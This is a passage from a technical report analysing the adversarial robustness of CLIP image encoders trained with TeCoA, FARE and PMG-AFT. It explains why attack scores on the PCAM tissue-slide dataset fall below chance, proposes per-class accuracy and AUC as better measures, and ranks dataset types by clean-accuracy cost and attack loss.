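PCAM can't show whether robustness carries over to tissue slides, because the original ViT-L/14 classifies only 52.0% of its images correctly, which is close to guessing between two classes. Robust accuracy on PCAM can still fall almost anywhere between 0% and 50%.

| Training, ViT-L/14 | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
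| TeCoA at 2/255 | 49.9% | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 50.0% | 41.9% | 17.2% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 50.0% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

The encoder trained with FARE at 4/255 probably gives every slide the same answer, which scores about 50% with or without an attack. This is a likelier explanation for its result in the last column than extreme robustness on medical images. It also fits the identical 50.2% at both radii, which in a sample of 1,000 slides would mean that 502 belonged to the class the encoder always names. Schlarmann and colleagues don't report the individual answers, so this is an inference. They also attacked PCAM with only one of their two losses, but that attack was strong enough to bring the encoders trained at 2/255 down to 16% and 17%.

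#### How a two-class score falls below chance

The score of 16% is below the 50% expected from guessing because the attacker knows the correct class of each slide and pushes the encoder towards the wrong one. It does not mean that the encoder has learned the correct answers and reverses them.

Let $m$ be the lead of "tumour" over "no tumour" for a slide, so that the encoder answers "tumour" when $m$ is positive. Suppose that the two classes are equally large, that $m$ has nothing to do with the true class, and that an attack can move $m$ by up to $a$ in either direction. A slide survives if its answer is correct and its lead is too large to reverse. Since half of all the answers are correct by luck,

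$$\text{robust accuracy}=\tfrac12\,P(|m|>a).$$

Two encoders that cannot detect tumours can differ in robust accuracy simply because their scores are at different distances from the boundary between the two answers. If the first encoder's leads are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, an attack that can move them by 0.01 cannot change its answer on half of the slides. Half of those answers are correct by chance, so robust accuracy is 25%. An attack twice as strong reduces it to zero. If the second encoder's leads are between 0.03 and 0.07, it calls every slide a tumour and neither attack can change that, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

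Applied to the table, the formula would mean that an attack at 4/255 can reverse the answer on about two thirds of slides for the encoders trained at 2/255, on 12% for TeCoA trained at 4/255 and on none for FARE trained at 4/255. Training at a larger radius probably makes the vectors harder to move, but the position of the boundary also matters, and that depends on the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* gives an example. It tests the same FARE image encoder, trained at 2/255, with a text encoder that had been trained to resist misspellings. Clean accuracy on PCAM is 59.9% instead of 50.0%, and robust accuracy at 2/255 is 22.1% instead of 41.9%. The images and the image encoder are the same in both tests, so most of the change must come from the text side. (The two studies also drew their samples separately, but sampling error is only about three points.)

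#### PMG-AFT: 57.6% or 17.8%

In Wang and colleagues' main results, PMG-AFT has a robust accuracy of 57.6% on PCAM under PGD at a radius of 1/255, its third-highest across 16 datasets, after STL-10 and CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, its robust accuracy on PCAM is 17.8%.

The PGD score is slightly above chance, so the model can't be giving every image the same answer. The attack left many answers unchanged, as it did for the undefended CLIP. The highest PGD score on PCAM, 58.7%, comes from the version of PMG-AFT that trains only a visual prompt, which is much less robust on average than the fine-tuned version.

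#### A better measure and a better test

Results like these would be easier to interpret with two more measures: accuracy on each class and the area under the curve (AUC), which the chest X-ray studies used. Per-class accuracy would expose a model that gives every slide the same answer, because it would score 100% on one class and 0% on the other. AUC depends only on how often tumour slides score higher than normal ones, not on where the boundary lies. In the example above, both imaginary encoders have an AUC of 0.5 on clean slides. If the attacker lowers every tumour slide's lead by 0.01 and raises every normal slide's by the same amount, both AUCs fall to 0.125, and the second encoder no longer appears robust.

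Even with either addition, PCAM can't test transfer if the encoder can't do the task, so the encoder must first learn something about tissue. The CLIP model in the chest X-ray tests had learned about X-rays, but its robust training also used them. Alhamoud and colleagues likewise trained on tissue slides.

To test whether robustness carries over from everyday photographs to tissue slides, researchers could take an encoder pre-trained on slides and their descriptions and make two robust versions of it, one trained on ImageNet and the other on slides from hospitals outside the test set. If the ImageNet version kept its clean accuracy and was nearly as accurate as the other under attack, robustness would have carried over. If its clean accuracy collapsed, the result would resemble the one for satellite images. The same design would work for EuroSAT with an encoder pre-trained on satellite images.

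### Ranking the types of dataset

The next table shows the average loss in clean accuracy and the average attack loss for each dataset type. It covers the two ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 4/255, again at an attack radius of 2/255. The averages were calculated for this report from the published scores and exclude PCAM because neither measure is very informative on that dataset.

| Type | Datasets | Clean cost, FARE | Clean cost, TeCoA | Attack loss, FARE | Attack loss, TeCoA |
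|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Fine-grained | 4 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 22.3 | 12.3 |
| Textures | 1 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Everyday objects | 4 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet variants | 2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 13.2 |

Both encoders lose the most clean accuracy on satellite images and the least on the ImageNet variants, with the other dataset groups in the same order between them. The two encoders trained at 2/255 show the same order. It is less stable on the small encoder, ViT-B/32. Of the six robust ViT-B/32 encoders that Xing and colleagues tested, four lose the most on satellite images, while TeCoA and TGA-ZSR lose the most on fine-grained datasets. The original ViT-B/32 is only 38.3% accurate on EuroSAT, so the robust versions had less accuracy to lose there.

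Attack loss has no such consistent order. For FARE, fine-grained datasets lose the most and satellite images the least. For TeCoA, satellite images lose the most, but all five types are within three points of each other. That is too close to rank them, because some types are represented by only one dataset of 1,000 images.

The two rankings differ partly because an attack can only remove correct answers that remain after training. FARE lost only 5.5 points under attack on EuroSAT, but that was two thirds of the 8.3 points by which its clean accuracy exceeded guessing. On textures, the attack removed 37% of its accuracy above guessing. On the fine-grained datasets, many of the correct answers that TeCoA loses in training may be the same ones that FARE keeps on clean images but loses under attack.

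The two losses probably also have different causes. Robust training seems to reduce clean accuracy more when the images or classes are unlike those used in that training, while attacks seem to reduce accuracy more when the correct class has only a small lead over the others. Satellite images differ greatly from ImageNet, so a clean test, which takes minutes, is enough to reveal most of the lost accuracy. On Stanford Cars, a clean test of FARE's encoder would miss the larger drop, which occurs under attack.
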